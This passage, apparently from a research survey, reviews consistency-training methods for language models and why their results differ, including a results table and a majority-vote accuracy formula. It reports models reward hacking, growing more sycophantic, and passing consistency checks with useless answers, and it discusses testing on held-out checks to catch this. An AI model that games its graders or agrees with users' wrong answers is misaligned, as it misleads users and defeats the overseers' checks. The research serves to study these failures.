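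*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested a similar penalty on a model that controls a robot. The robot succeeded 84.4% of the time with the original instructions and 81.2% with phrasings kept out of training. Paraphrasing lowered the success rate by 2.8 points with the penalty and by 4.0 points in a control run, a difference well within the margin of error.

Consistency training can also spread bad behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained models to misbehave in specific ways and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. One kind trains the model's internal activity on a prompt with a misleading cue to match its activity on the same prompt without the cue. This reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's grading, by 55 percentage points. But it increased sycophancy, here meaning agreement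 with a user's wrong answer, by 19 points.

Some of the drop in reward hacking may be unrelated to consistency. Training models on their own answers, without comparing or selecting those answers, reduced reward hacking by 7 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged.

Earlier studies had found that this kind of training reinforced good behaviour. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to their models, which were already sycophantic before this training and often gave sycophantic answers even without the cue. This explanation doesn't fit their published example well, because the version without the cue only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and gives the model no opinion to agree with.

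When training makes two outputs agree, either one can change. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models so that the rules they state predict what they do. If a model states a rule that implies refusing a request but then complies, training may teach it to refuse or to state a looser rule, and both count as success.

### Why the results differ

Most of these methods helped in one setting and failed in another:

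| Method | Better result | Worse result |
|---|---|---|
| ConCoRD | Estimated relations: F1 rose to 0.914 | Handwritten rules: more consistent, but F1 rose only to 0.862 |
| ArbitrageForecaster | Expected evidence: slightly more accurate | Negation: less accurate |
| Training on a suite | Sentiment: large gains on new skills | Reading: ordinary accuracy collapsed |
| ICM | Truthfulness: close to correct labels | Poems about the sun: no better than chance |
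| Matching internal activity | Less reward hacking | More sycophancy |

One likely reason is how often the model was right to begin with. Suppose a developer asks a yes-or-no question in three wordings and replaces all three answers with the majority. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three independent answers are each correct with probability p, their majority is correct with probability 0.90 when p = 0.8 and 0.35 when p = 0.4. Making the answers agree with the majority therefore improves accuracy in the first case and reduces it in the second. Consistent errors don't change, because there is no disagreement to resolve.

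Similarly, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that self-improvement methods such as ICM succeed when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that generated the data. This fits ICM's success with familiar ideas such as truthfulness and its failure with an arbitrary taste in poems.

A model can also have the right information but fail to use it in its answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes two base models that answered "False" to nearly every negated statement, although classifiers could extract the correct answer from the models' internal activity. Ordinary post-training fixed these answers but hardly changed answers to statements about diverse facts, where the models were limited by the information they had. Consistency training may have the same limit, since it supplies no new facts.

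The starting model can't explain all of these results. ArbitrageForecaster began with the same model each time, and its accuracy rose or fell depending only on which check was used. The reading models were already good at their task, but training on the suite ruined them because a useless answer could pass.

### Testing with new checks

A model's passing a check is much weaker evidence of good reasoning once a developer has trained the model on that check. Testing it on new sentences built from the same templates doesn't solve this. The models trained on duplicate questions scored 93.3 on new cases of skills they had practised, but 80.1 on skills they hadn't. A tester therefore has to keep whole skills and types of relation out of training.

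*Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023) applies this idea to prompts that list the behaviour a developer wants. A prompt might include the rule that changing a person's name shouldn't affect the sentiment of a review. The tester then removes the rule that applies to the question and asks again, to find out whether the model is only following the list.

Testers can also write new checks after training. Paleka and colleagues suggest using a second system to search for questions on which the forecaster will contradict itself. They also suggest drawing checks at random during training, which would make it harder to pass by answering 50% to everything.

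New checks can expose a model that has learned to pass only the old ones. They may not expose the model that calls a whale a fish with gills, if its other answers about whales have changed to match. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people most want to train without labels on tasks where they have no labels to test with.
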